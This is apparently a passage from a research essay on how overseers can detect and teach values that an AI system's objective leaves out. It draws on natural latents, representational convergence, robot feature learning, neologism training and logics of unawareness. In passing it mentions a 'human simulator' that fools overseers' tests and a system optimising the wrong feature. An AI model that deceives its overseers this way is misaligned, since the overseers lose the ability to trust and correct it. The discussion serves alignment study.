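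Naturalness is enough because any information found in both X₁ and X₂ must pass through Bob's latent. Otherwise, X₁ and X₂ would still be connected once his latent was known. By redundancy, Alice's latent can be read from either side, so it consists entirely of this shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it. Naturalness is also necessary. Suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent, which is allowed because once X₁ is known, looking at it again adds no information about X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant.

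This requires very little of the system. If the overseer's variable is natural, the system's own latent can take any form, however strange, as long as it accounts for the connection between the two observations.

Take two discussion groups on the recommender's site. The whole site is either friendly or hostile, and each group's posts show which. Each group also talks about either sport or music, independently of the other. The site's mood is a natural latent, because either group reveals it and nothing else connects them. The system may use quite different categories, say four numbered types of site:

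| Type | Mood of the site | First group's topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friendly | Sport |
| 2 | Hostile | Sport |
| 3 | Friendly | Music |
| 4 | Hostile | Music |

The system has no variable for friendliness, but the translation is easy because types 1 and 3 are friendly. Now suppose the designers also care about one user who never posts and who has a 50% chance of being happy, whatever the mood. Their latent then consists of the mood and this user's happiness. It still satisfies mediation, but neither group's posts contain any information about whether this user is happy. A system that tracks only the mood predicts every post just as well, and the silent user's happiness can't be computed from its variable.

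Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version of their theorem that tolerates small errors. In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The second batch nearly determines which side came up more often in the first. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a question with two equally likely answers, and comes mostly from coins that are almost fair. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about twice that uncertainty, or 0.12 bits, about the first batch's result.

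A weaker kind of natural latent is easier to find. It requires only that someone who has seen either X₁ or X₂ would learn nothing more about the latent from seeing the other. In 2026 Lorell used language models to produce a computer-checked proof that wherever an approximate latent of this weaker kind exists, so does one of the strict kind, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Others have since reduced the factor to 96, and tests suggest that the true figure is about 2. With a factor of 96, an error of 0.01 bits could grow to 0.96 bits, which is nearly all the information in a yes-or-no variable, while a factor of 2 would limit it to 0.02 bits.

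The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two observations, and even a small difference can sometimes break the guarantee. Yet an overseer would often use an AI system because it predicts better than people do. The theorem shows only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell say that people and AI systems would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, over which parts of the world. A human simulator could pass every test in ARC's vault even if the diamond's location were a perfect natural latent.

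### Which values might fail the conditions

The case of the silent user illustrates a large class of values. People care about private suffering, promises nobody else witnessed, and whether a partner's affection is sincere. Each of these may leave few or no traces in the world, but redundancy requires at least two separate traces, each enough on its own to establish the fact.

The case of general moral and social concepts is less clear. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a 2026 essay, criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and very rarely treating friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It proposes test cases ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, but does not yet work through any of them.

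Commenters on the essay suggest two harder cases. One commenter doubts that "chair" is a natural concept. Rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats share little except that one person can sit on them, so a mind with no interest in sitting might never group them together. Human values could often be like this, since people may group things by what those things do for them. Community well-being might include being able to ask a stupid question, finding old friends online and not dreading the next notification, with no single variable behind all three.

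The other case is honesty. A poisoned ant trap deceives ants, yet few people would call it dishonest, perhaps because people do not think of ants as something they communicate with. The commenter worries that a superintelligent system might see humans the same way. Even if the system had a variable for causing false beliefs, that variable would not distinguish dishonesty from other ways of causing them.

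The choice of observations can also lead to the wrong latent. Suppose the video site uses two viewers' reactions to a clip to judge whether it is cruel. Both reactions depend on how the clip appears. If it hides an animal's pain, both viewers will be fooled in the same way, and the natural latent between their reactions will be apparent cruelty. This is the human simulator again, and it arises even though both conditions hold. Comparing a viewer's reaction with a vet's examination would be better, because staging that fools the viewer might not fool the vet.

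### Whether separately trained networks learn the same concepts

Wentworth and Lorell think minds in the same world tend to arrive at similar concepts. They point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings beforehand. Engineers can also merge parts of separately trained networks and get something that works.

The best-known claim of this kind is the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024. It holds that neural networks come to represent the world in the same way as they become more capable, even when they are trained on different kinds of data. A network represents each item as a long list of numbers, so researchers can treat items as points in a space and measure which lie close together. They can give pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, and compare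 which items lie close together in each.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the reported similarity came from the way researchers measured it. Many measures compare the arrangements as a whole, and these give two unrelated networks a positive score by chance. That score grows with the width of the networks relative to the number of items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to choose from, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Larger networks can therefore look more alike just because of their size.

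Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold that the shuffled scores seldom exceeded, subtracted it from the real score, and rescaled the result so that perfect agreement still scored 1. A raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.07 if the threshold is 0.25, and 0.29 if the threshold is 0.02.

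After this correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. The researchers measure this agreement by listing the k items closest to each item in each network and counting how many appear on both lists. Unrelated networks of any width would share a fraction k/(n − 1) of their neighbours among n items, or about 1 per cent for ten neighbours among 1,000 items. Real vision and language models shared significantly more than chance, although the distances to neighbours did not match.

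*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues), a reply from September 2026, argues that agreement extends further. It points out that the earlier comparison changed two things at once. The local measure used only which items were related, while the global ones also depended on distances or other quantities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that does not compare distances. The measure takes each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that two networks' trees share. With 1,000 items, each tree has 999 links, and two unrelated trees would share about two. After the same correction, agreement on these links was robust and generally rose with the models' capability. Networks for video and text showed the same pattern.

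You and colleagues then kept the shared links but also required the networks to agree on their lengths. They weighted each link by exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂|/τ), where D₁ and D₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two networks and τ sets how much disagreement to tolerate. As they lowered τ from 1 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001, agreement weakened and its rise with capability flattened out. This is partly because of the formula. A link whose lengths differ by 10 per cent counts for 0.91 when τ is 1 but for less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01, and once most links count for almost nothing, agreement has little room to rise with capability. The result still gives no reason to expect distances to match closely.

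How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants to do. A site that rates each clip by its nearest neighbours mainly needs a way to tell which clips are alike, and different networks seem increasingly to group clips in similar ways. An attribute in a proxy is a quantity, so the overseer also needs to know how much of it there is, which can't be determined just from networks grouping clips similarly.

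Theory supports a stronger kind of agreement under special conditions. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that a training method called LeJEPA recovers the world's latent variables up to a linear map, meaning that each true variable is a weighted sum of the learned ones. If two networks recovered the same variables in this way, a linear map would also translate between the networks. The proof covers a broad class of worlds in which the variables change according to fixed rules with random noise added. It does not show that a community's well-being is one of those variables, and in ARC's vault the training data would still not settle which variable the word "diamond" refers to.

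The evidence from trained networks has a similar gap. These scores are averages over many items, so they can hide a complete failure on a rare one. Two networks that agreed on every neighbour except for the 1 per cent of items that involve some value would still score 0.99. Convergence between networks may also come from similar training data and objectives. Christiano and colleagues think networks could become less comprehensible as they surpass human abilities. Two recommenders trained on the same clicks could agree almost perfectly while both lacking any variable for community well-being. The designers would then have to teach the system that feature before they could add it to the objective.

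## Detecting a missing attribute and teaching it to the system

An overseer can add an attribute to the proxy only if they can state it and the system can represent it. The attributes that meet both conditions form the *shared vocabulary*. Researchers have tried to enlarge this vocabulary, mostly with robot arms and language models. Some methods help a system detect that an attribute is missing. Others let a person teach the attribute without naming it, or try to work out a name for it from people's past choices.

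### Corrections that no known feature explains

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee to a table. Roboticists call an attribute that a robot can compute a *feature*, and this robot has only one, the cup's height above the table. Its owner keeps pushing the arm to turn the cup upright. An ordinary learning algorithm treats every push as being about a feature it has, so it keeps changing the weight on height, and the arm wobbles up and down. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a way for a robot to detect that none of its features explains the pushes.

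Bobu and colleagues' method assumes that people tend to get what they want with little effort. A number β measures how well a person's pushes on the robot fit this assumption. If β is zero, the pushes are random, and the higher it is, the more efficient they are. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, but this one estimates it from each push and treats a low value as a sign that the robot lacks a feature.

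Let u be the push, written as a list of k numbers, and let u* be the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The probability of the push is then proportional to

β^(k/2) · exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where λ is the weight the person puts on saving effort. The difference in the brackets is the wasted effort. A high β makes wasted effort very unlikely, but the factor in front favours a high β when little effort goes to waste. The value that makes the observed push most probable is

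β̂ = k ÷ 2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

For example, suppose λ is 1 and pushes go only down and sideways, so k is 2. The robot represents only height, so u* is the downward part of the push and the sideways part counts as waste.

| Push | Down | Sideways | Wasted effort | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, mostly down | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 25 |
| Firm, mostly sideways | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gentle, mostly sideways | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 |

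The two firm pushes give the intended results, but the gentle one exposes a weakness. Waste is measured by the square of the force, so a light sideways tap appears better explained than a firm, accurate downward push. A single light tap does little harm because it hardly changes the robot's weights, but a missing attribute is harder to detect when the person pushes hesitantly.

The method also works when someone guides the arm along a whole path. In one test the robot could represent three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When twelve people steered the cup around the laptop, ten of the paths gave the robot high confidence that they cared about the laptop. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a feature it could not represent, the robot's confidence was low whatever weights it gave the three features.

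When people started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot wrongly concluded with high confidence that people were trying to avoid the laptop. The robot can also have low confidence when it already has the right feature. By its measure, the best way to stay close to the table was to lower the cup to the tabletop immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single path looked like weak evidence for that feature.

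In a further study, twelve people pushed the robot arm to correct it while it moved, and the robot discounted the pushes it could not explain. It ended closer to the desired behaviour than a robot that learned from every push, and did no worse when the pushes concerned a feature it knew. Discounting pushes kept the robot from learning something false about height, but did not teach it to hold the cup upright.

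Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could either ignore the correction or stop and ask. When the overseer cannot name the missing attribute, a robot that ignores a correction it cannot explain discards the only evidence the overseer can give it. A robot that stops has in effect received the off signal from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's game.

Detection also gets harder as systems improve. A robot with many features can explain almost any single correction with some combination of them, and Bobu and colleagues expect that only a large and varied set of corrections would reveal that a feature is missing. Large neural networks can fit almost any pattern of feedback, so a poor fit is a less useful warning for them than it was for a robot arm with three features.

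### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

Once the robot has detected that a feature is missing, a person can try to teach it. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called Feature Expansive Reward Learning, in which the person demonstrates the missing feature by itself. To teach the robot to keep away from a laptop, the person holds the robot's arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it outwards until it is far enough away. This movement is called a *feature trace*. The person doesn't have to name the feature or assign numbers to it, but must make sure that each position shows less of it than the one before.

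A neural network then learns a function φ that gives each position a value. For an earlier position s and a later one s′ on the same trace, training raises the probability

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) ÷ (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

which is 0.5 when the two values are equal and 0.88 when φ(s) is greater by 2. A second part of the training makes the starting points of all the traces equal in value, and likewise the end points. The method needs few traces because each contains many comparisons. A trace of 31 positions, the average in one experiment, has 31 × 30 ÷ 2 = 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces have 4,650.

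Bobu and colleagues taught a real robot arm features such as height above the table, whether a cup was upright, and distance from a person, which counted more in front of the person than at the side. Four traces were enough to teach the table and laptop features. The hardest feature penalised passing between two objects, and the robot learned only its general shape.

The network could learn these features because its input contained the measurements they depended on: the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the hand. When it received positions and orientation together, it learned accidental correlations, so the researchers trained each feature on only one of the two. Someone therefore had to know whether the missing feature depended on position or orientation. The recommender's designers would find it hard to choose the right measurements if they could not yet say what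 was missing.

A trace also gives only the order of an attribute's values, not how far apart they are. If it passes through points 0, 10, 20 and 30 centimetres from the laptop, the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit the order, but so do 9, 4, 1 and 0. A proxy needs the actual amounts because it has to trade one attribute against another. In the experiments, the learned values were mostly close to the true ones, perhaps because the features were fairly simple distances and angles.

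The researchers compared their method with a network that learned the whole objective at once from demonstrations. When the robot had two features and lacked a third, teaching the missing feature separately produced a more accurate objective at every amount of data, even though the network received more data points. The advantage remained when twelve novices taught the feature by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. It disappeared when the robot started with no features and had to combine several that novices had taught.

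Those novices taught features that the researchers had described to them. Bobu and colleagues did not test whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, and they point out that someone may want comfort, for example, without knowing how to demonstrate it. Their method assumes that a person who intervenes knows what they are trying to correct. An overseer who only senses that the recommender has got worse could rank past versions of the site from better to worse. But that ranking would be a trace of overall utility, so the system would learn a mixture of well-being, revenue and everything else.

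### Asking about what earlier teaching neglected

A robot can also ask questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people who teach several things at once attend to some and neglect others. For example, someone might steer a knife carefully around a hot stove but pay little attention to how close it gets to other people.

The robot sorts its features by how well the demonstrations taught them, and a language model identifies those irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards what it has learned about the neglected ones, and pulls the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero. It then shows the person two movements at a time, and the person picks the better one. The robot selects the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, and these pairs mainly differ in the neglected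 features. It can also show the person which feature to look at.

In simulation, the behaviour the robot rated best after five questions was on average 13.0 per cent better than with the standard way of choosing questions. After ten questions, it was 11.3 per cent better. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in one of the twenty set-ups. In a study with twelve people, the targeted questions and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and using both helped more. In that study, the researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of features, so they did not test its own diagnosis on people.

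Participants found the questions easier with an explanation, but did not feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn. One was not sure "how much to prioritize" the feature against the others. The simulations showed the same problem when only one feature had been neglected. Explanations helped at first and then made the results worse, because answers about that feature alone gave no information about how to balance it against the rest.

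Merker and colleagues assume that the robot already has a list of candidate features, so a neglected feature is on the list and lacks only a reliable weight. If the overseer cares about something that is not on the list, the robot will not ask about it. If the overseer cares about a listed feature that the language model judges irrelevant, the method pulls that feature's weight towards zero, and the overseer's answers do not correct this when the robot directs attention to other features.

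The rule for choosing questions even excludes the ones that could reveal a missing attribute. If two options are equal on every listed feature, the robot's model predicts a 50 per cent chance of either answer, whatever the weights are. The robot therefore expects to learn nothing from asking which option a person prefers, and it never asks. But a person who consistently prefers one of them must be responding to something outside the list.

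The recommender's designers could use this as a test by showing, say, 20 users two versions of the site with the same revenue, engagement and diversity. If nothing else mattered to the users, the chance of 16 or more agreeing on which version was better would be only about 1.2 per cent. Such agreement would be good evidence that an attribute is missing. A set of such versions, ordered from best to worst, would also be a feature trace of the missing attribute, because the attributes already named stay constant across it. If two attributes were missing, the system would learn a blend of both. The designers would also have to find versions that differ in well-being without knowing to look for it.

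### Training a new word into a language model

Researchers can add a word directly to a language model, which represents each word as a list of numbers called its *embedding*. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added an invented word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They adjusted only the new word's embedding until requests using the word produced answers like the examples they supplied. Training also used the model's ordinary answers as a contrast. They trained words for seven concepts, with 700 questions per concept and three example answers per question.

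They also asked the model what the new word meant. A larger model condensed the replies into a description, and the researchers replaced the word with this description to see whether it had the same effect. They did the same with single words that the model offered as synonyms. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the examples each description or synonym closed.

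| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

An overseer who could collect examples of an unnamed value might still not get a useful name for it this way, because a description that works on the model may mean very little to a person. In an early trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. No person would use "lack" to mean brief, and Hewitt and colleagues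 call such words *machine-only synonyms*.

Longer descriptions have the same problem. The one for wrong answers scored 127 per cent, but its instructions are to reply with a random word or a string of characters, or to refuse. A reader would think the new word meant broken output. The test measures a description's effect on the score, so a misleading description can pass it.

The seven concepts also had names before the experiment began, since the researchers produced the examples by asking a strong model for flattering answers, short answers and so on. Another experiment came closer to a nameless concept by using answers to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer, a property that people would struggle to describe. The new word produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for a prompt containing five examples. For short answers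 the prompt did better, with 92 per cent against 74. An overseer with an unnamed value would have to select examples by feel, without a calculation like the one that selected the probable answers.

Because the rest of the model stays fixed, the new word can only call up behaviour the model is already capable of. It gives people and the model a shared term for a distinction the model can already make. It may therefore help when the overseer cannot find the right variable in a system's ontology, but not when the ontology lacks that variable. A proxy would also require the model to judge how much of the quality an answer has, which is a different task from producing answers that have it.

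### Chess ideas that nobody has named

People can also learn distinctions from a system. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the program for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all former or current world champions.

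Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with inferior ones, and looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity that separated them. If z⁺ is the activity at some step of the preferred line and z⁻ the activity at the same step of an inferior line, they required v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, and kept v as simple as possible. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They kept only the directions that an earlier version of AlphaZero had not mastered but could learn from example positions, which removed 97.6 per cent. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining directions because these did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

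Each grandmaster solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
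| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, and the net gain was eleven puzzles. With these counts, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32, so the average gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero.

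The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. They did run this comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from a concept's own examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

In one concept, a bishop move provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn. The advance weakens the king's defences enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still stand better. The grandmaster who studied this concept found AlphaZero's plan in none of the first four puzzles but in two of the next four. The concept combines several familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, so the paper describes it only roughly. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds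 that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, which suggests that they could see the idea but did not yet trust it.

This suggests that experts can learn a distinction from a few examples without having a name for it, much as McDowell thinks people learn to be kind. But chess players have a reason to accept AlphaZero's choices because it wins, and there is no similar record to show that a system is right about what an overseer values. If the recommender showed its designers pairs of sites and they gradually came to sort them as it did, they might have recognised a value they already held or adopted a new one from the system.

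### Criteria that people never stated

People seldom say why they chose one answer over another, but a large set of choices may show the reason. The usual model, called Bradley-Terry, gives each feature a weight and calculates the chance of choosing an answer from the weighted differences between the two answers' features. Suppose that in pairs otherwise alike, people choose the answer that agrees with the user 70 per cent of the time. The weight on agreement is then ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85, even if nobody mentioned agreement as a criterion.

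*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns such patterns into written principles that explain a set of choices, and uses language models to evaluate those principles. People can then inspect the principles for unintended biases. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) finds that a small set of preferences accounts for choices across many topics.

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. *From Weights to Words* (2026) therefore collects feedback in ordinary language as well, and models a person's preferences with only a few dimensions that people can interpret. It also looks for meaningful dimensions that automatic searches have missed.

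These methods can find a criterion that people used without noticing, but the overseer still has to read the description of it and judge whether they want more of what it describes. For example, people who choose answers that agree with the user could be acting on a value or on a weakness for flattery, and their choices would look the same.

Raters' choices can also show that the list of criteria is incomplete, just as a robot's poor fit can. Suppose raters see some pairs twice and make the same choice 82 per cent of the time. If they favour one answer in each pair with a probability of 0.9, they will repeat their choices at this rate, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A complete account of their criteria could then predict up to 90 per cent of their choices. If the written principles predict only 70 per cent, much of the difference may come from criteria that nobody has put into words, though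 the size of the gap does not show what those criteria are.

OnlineRubrics and similar methods, which add criteria to a rubric during training, search for missing criteria in fresh answers, so they can catch faults missing from a fixed set of old choices. But because OnlineRubrics compares pairs of answers, a fault equally present in every answer never shows up as a difference. If a medical model is always slightly condescending, no pair will prompt a criterion about respect. In OnlineRubrics, the language model also determines which differences count as quality, so a person takes part only if they read the new criteria and recognise which ones match what they value.

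### What a person must still be able to do

Each method replaces the demand for a word with some other demand on the person, and each also needs something from the system.

| Method | What the person must do | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a poor fit | Notice that something is wrong and push back | Few enough features that a poor fit shows |
| Feature traces | Order cases by the missing attribute alone | Measurements that the attribute depends on |
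| Targeted questions | Compare two cases | The attribute on its list of candidates |
| New words in a language model | Pick out examples that have the quality | The ability to produce the quality |
| Concepts from AlphaZero | Learn a distinction from examples and decide whether to accept it | The distinction, and choices worth imitating |
| Searching choices and growing rubrics | Choose consistently and recognise a description | Words for the criterion |

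None of these methods works for an attribute that people do not react to. If nobody can tell a site with more well-being from one with less, there are no corrections to explain, no order to demonstrate and no pattern in the choices. This can happen even with an attribute people care about, if it falls too slowly for anyone to notice from one revision to the next. Designers who keep old versions can make some slow losses noticeable by showing people the current version beside a much earlier one. The two versions must match on everything else, or gains in revenue and engagement may hide the loss.

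Other attributes are hard to separate from a feature the system already has. The people who kept the cup away from their bodies were acting on a real preference, but their paths were equally consistent with keeping it away from the laptop. More paths like these would only have increased the robot's confidence in the wrong feature. To expose the mistake, someone has to find a case where the preference and the feature favour different paths, and they will not look for one unless they already suspect that the system has learned something other than what people meant. A system that optimises the wrong feature may find such a case by itself, but by then it may already have caused harm.

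Some attributes, such as the happiness of a user who never posts, leave no trace in the system's records. The system cannot learn to detect that happiness from the site's logs, however they are ordered. The designers would have to collect new data, for example by asking the silent users how they are.

Attributes that have never varied are the hardest to detect and teach, because old versions of the site offer no contrast to demonstrate. Trying out changes on one small site could create a contrast, but somebody would have to choose which changes to try.

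## What theories of unawareness can and cannot represent

An overseer who suspects that an attribute is missing might want to build that suspicion into the system, so that it allows for values nobody has thought of. This requires a formal model that includes a possibility its agent has not considered. Economists and logicians have worked on such models since the 1980s, partly to explain why people sign contracts with gaps.

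*Unawareness* means not having thought of a possibility at all, which differs from thinking it unlikely or even impossible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, offer a way to tell them apart. Saying that an event might or might not happen conveys no information, yet it can change the decision of someone who had not thought of the event. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that a person who gives an event zero probability would willingly bet everything against it. By contrast, a person who is unaware of the event has not thought about its absence either, and acts as if neither mattered.

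The difference between being unaware of something and giving it zero probability matters for revision. Dekel and colleagues observe that if two parties gave zero probability to everything their contract left out, they would see no advantage in a short contract over a long one. Similarly, designers who were certain that their proxy was complete would have no reason to schedule another revision in case they had missed something.

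### A theorem about knowing every possibility

The standard model of knowledge starts from a set Ω of *states*, each a complete description of how things might be. An *event* is any set of these states, such as those in which well-being has fallen. For an event E, K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has happened, and ¬E is the set of states outside E.

Some economists hoped to fit unawareness into this model with a small change. In an example from John Geanakoplos, a scientist runs a routine experiment, and it has never occurred to her that the ozone layer might be disintegrating. In state a, it is disintegrating, and she learns this from a strange result. In state b, it is not, and she learns nothing because the result is what she expected, so the model lists both a and b as possible for her. In state b, she does not know that the ozone layer is disintegrating. She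 also does not know that she lacks this knowledge, because she cannot rule out being in state a, where she would have it. This resembles unawareness, but Dekel and colleagues ask how she can consider state a possible without recognising what it means.

The same three economists proved a general result in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998). They write U(E) for the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E, and impose three conditions on it.

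- *Plausibility*: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
- *KU introspection*: K(U(E)) = ∅. An agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event E, though it may know that it is unaware of something.
- *AU introspection*: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

A doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS in this sense. She did not foresee such a disease, so she had no reason to notice that she knew nothing about it. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have realised that she did not know, but the question would already have made her aware of AIDS.

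The last assumption is *necessitation*, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that in every state the agent knows that the true state is in Ω. Any model that describes knowledge by listing the states the agent considers possible has this property, because every state on such a list belongs to Ω. The theorem is that an agent meeting all four conditions is aware of everything.

1. Suppose that in some state the agent is unaware of E. By AU introspection, it is also unaware of U(E).
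2. Now apply plausibility to U(E) in place of E. The agent does not know that it does not know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, the agent does not know U(E) in any state. The event "the agent does not know U(E)" therefore holds in every state, so it is Ω itself.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together mean that the agent does not know Ω.
5. By necessitation, the agent knows Ω in every state. The state supposed in step 1 therefore cannot exist, and U(E) is empty.

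In symbols, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

Giving up necessitation helps little if the agent can still draw simple inferences. Suppose that whenever it knows an event, it also knows every event that contains it. Every event lies inside Ω, so an agent that does not know Ω knows nothing. The agent could therefore be unaware of something only if it knew nothing.

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the standard model's use of the same states as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If the recommender's designers have never thought of well-being, their states should be less complete than those of an analyst who has. "Visits rise" would be a complete state for the designers, while the analyst would distinguish a rise with high well-being from a rise with low well-being. Dekel and colleagues sketch a model with separate states for the agent,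 in which a proposition the agent has not thought of is neither true nor false.

### Whether the axioms must hold everywhere

The theorem requires the three axioms to hold in every state of the model. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the arguments for the axioms apply only to what they call *real* states, which represent situations the model is meant to describe. The other states are included only to specify what the agent knows or fails to know in the real ones.

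Three states, r, s and t, are enough to show the difference. Let the event E hold in r and s but not in t, and let only r be real.

| State | States the agent considers possible there | Does E hold? | Is the agent aware of E? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r (real) | r, s and t | Yes | No |
| s (imagined) | s | Yes | No |
| t (imagined) | t | No | Yes |

In r, the agent does not know E, because it cannot rule out t. It also does not know that it does not know E, because it cannot rule out s, where it would know E. The event "the agent is unaware of E" holds in r and s, exactly where E does, so the agent is unaware of that event too. It does not know that it is unaware of E, because it cannot rule out t. All three axioms hold for E in r, and the agent knows Ω. KU introspection fails only in s, where the agent knows exactly what it is unaware of, but no situation the model describes is like that.

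This agent is aware of the negation of E but not of E, which is odd. Fritz and Lederman also give a four-state model without this feature, so avoiding the theorem's conclusion does not require it.

Allowing for unawareness in the standard model restricts what "aware" can mean. Fritz and Lederman prove that if an agent aware of "p and q" must be aware of p and of q, and an agent aware of "not p" must be aware of p, then the standard model rules out unawareness, even with axioms imposed only in real states. The standard model treats two sentences as the same event if they are true in the same states. E is therefore the same event as "E and Ω", so an agent aware of E is aware of Ω. Ω is the negation of the empty event, so the agent is also aware of the empty event. The empty event is the same as "the empty event and F" for any F, so the agent is aware of F.

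Fritz and Lederman think the rule about "and" may be right for the ability to process a sentence but is wrong for two other kinds of awareness: attention, and having the concepts needed to think of something. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory fails to attend to the fact that the dog did nothing in the night, though he understands it as soon as Holmes mentions it. An executive who forgets to list an objective has a similar lapse of attention. An overseer who cannot name an attribute may instead lack the concept of it, though the two cases can be hard to tell apart from outside.

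### Richer and poorer vocabularies

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) instead replaces the single set of states with many, each written in its own vocabulary, and arranges them in a *lattice*, an ordering from poorer vocabularies to richer ones. The recommender needs four sets if the only facts are whether visits rise or fall and whether well-being is high or low.

| Vocabulary | States |
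|---|---|
| Visits and well-being | Rise and high; rise and low; fall and high; fall and low |
| Visits only | Rise; fall |
| Well-being only | High; low |
| Neither | One blank state |

A state's *projection* in a poorer vocabulary is what remains of its description after deleting the facts that vocabulary cannot express. "Rise and low" projects to "rise" in the second row and to "low" in the third. The event "well-being is low" consists of every state, in any row, whose description includes "low". Its negation consists of every state whose description includes "high". The other three states, "rise", "fall" and the blank one, belong to neither.

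Suppose the true state is "rise and low", but the designers consider only the state "rise" possible. They know that visits have risen but are unaware of well-being, because the state "rise" cannot describe it. The three axioms hold, but the proof fails at step 3 because the event "the designers do not know that they are unaware of low well-being" no longer holds in every state. It holds only in states that can describe well-being, so the designers can fail to know it while knowing everything that their vocabulary can express.

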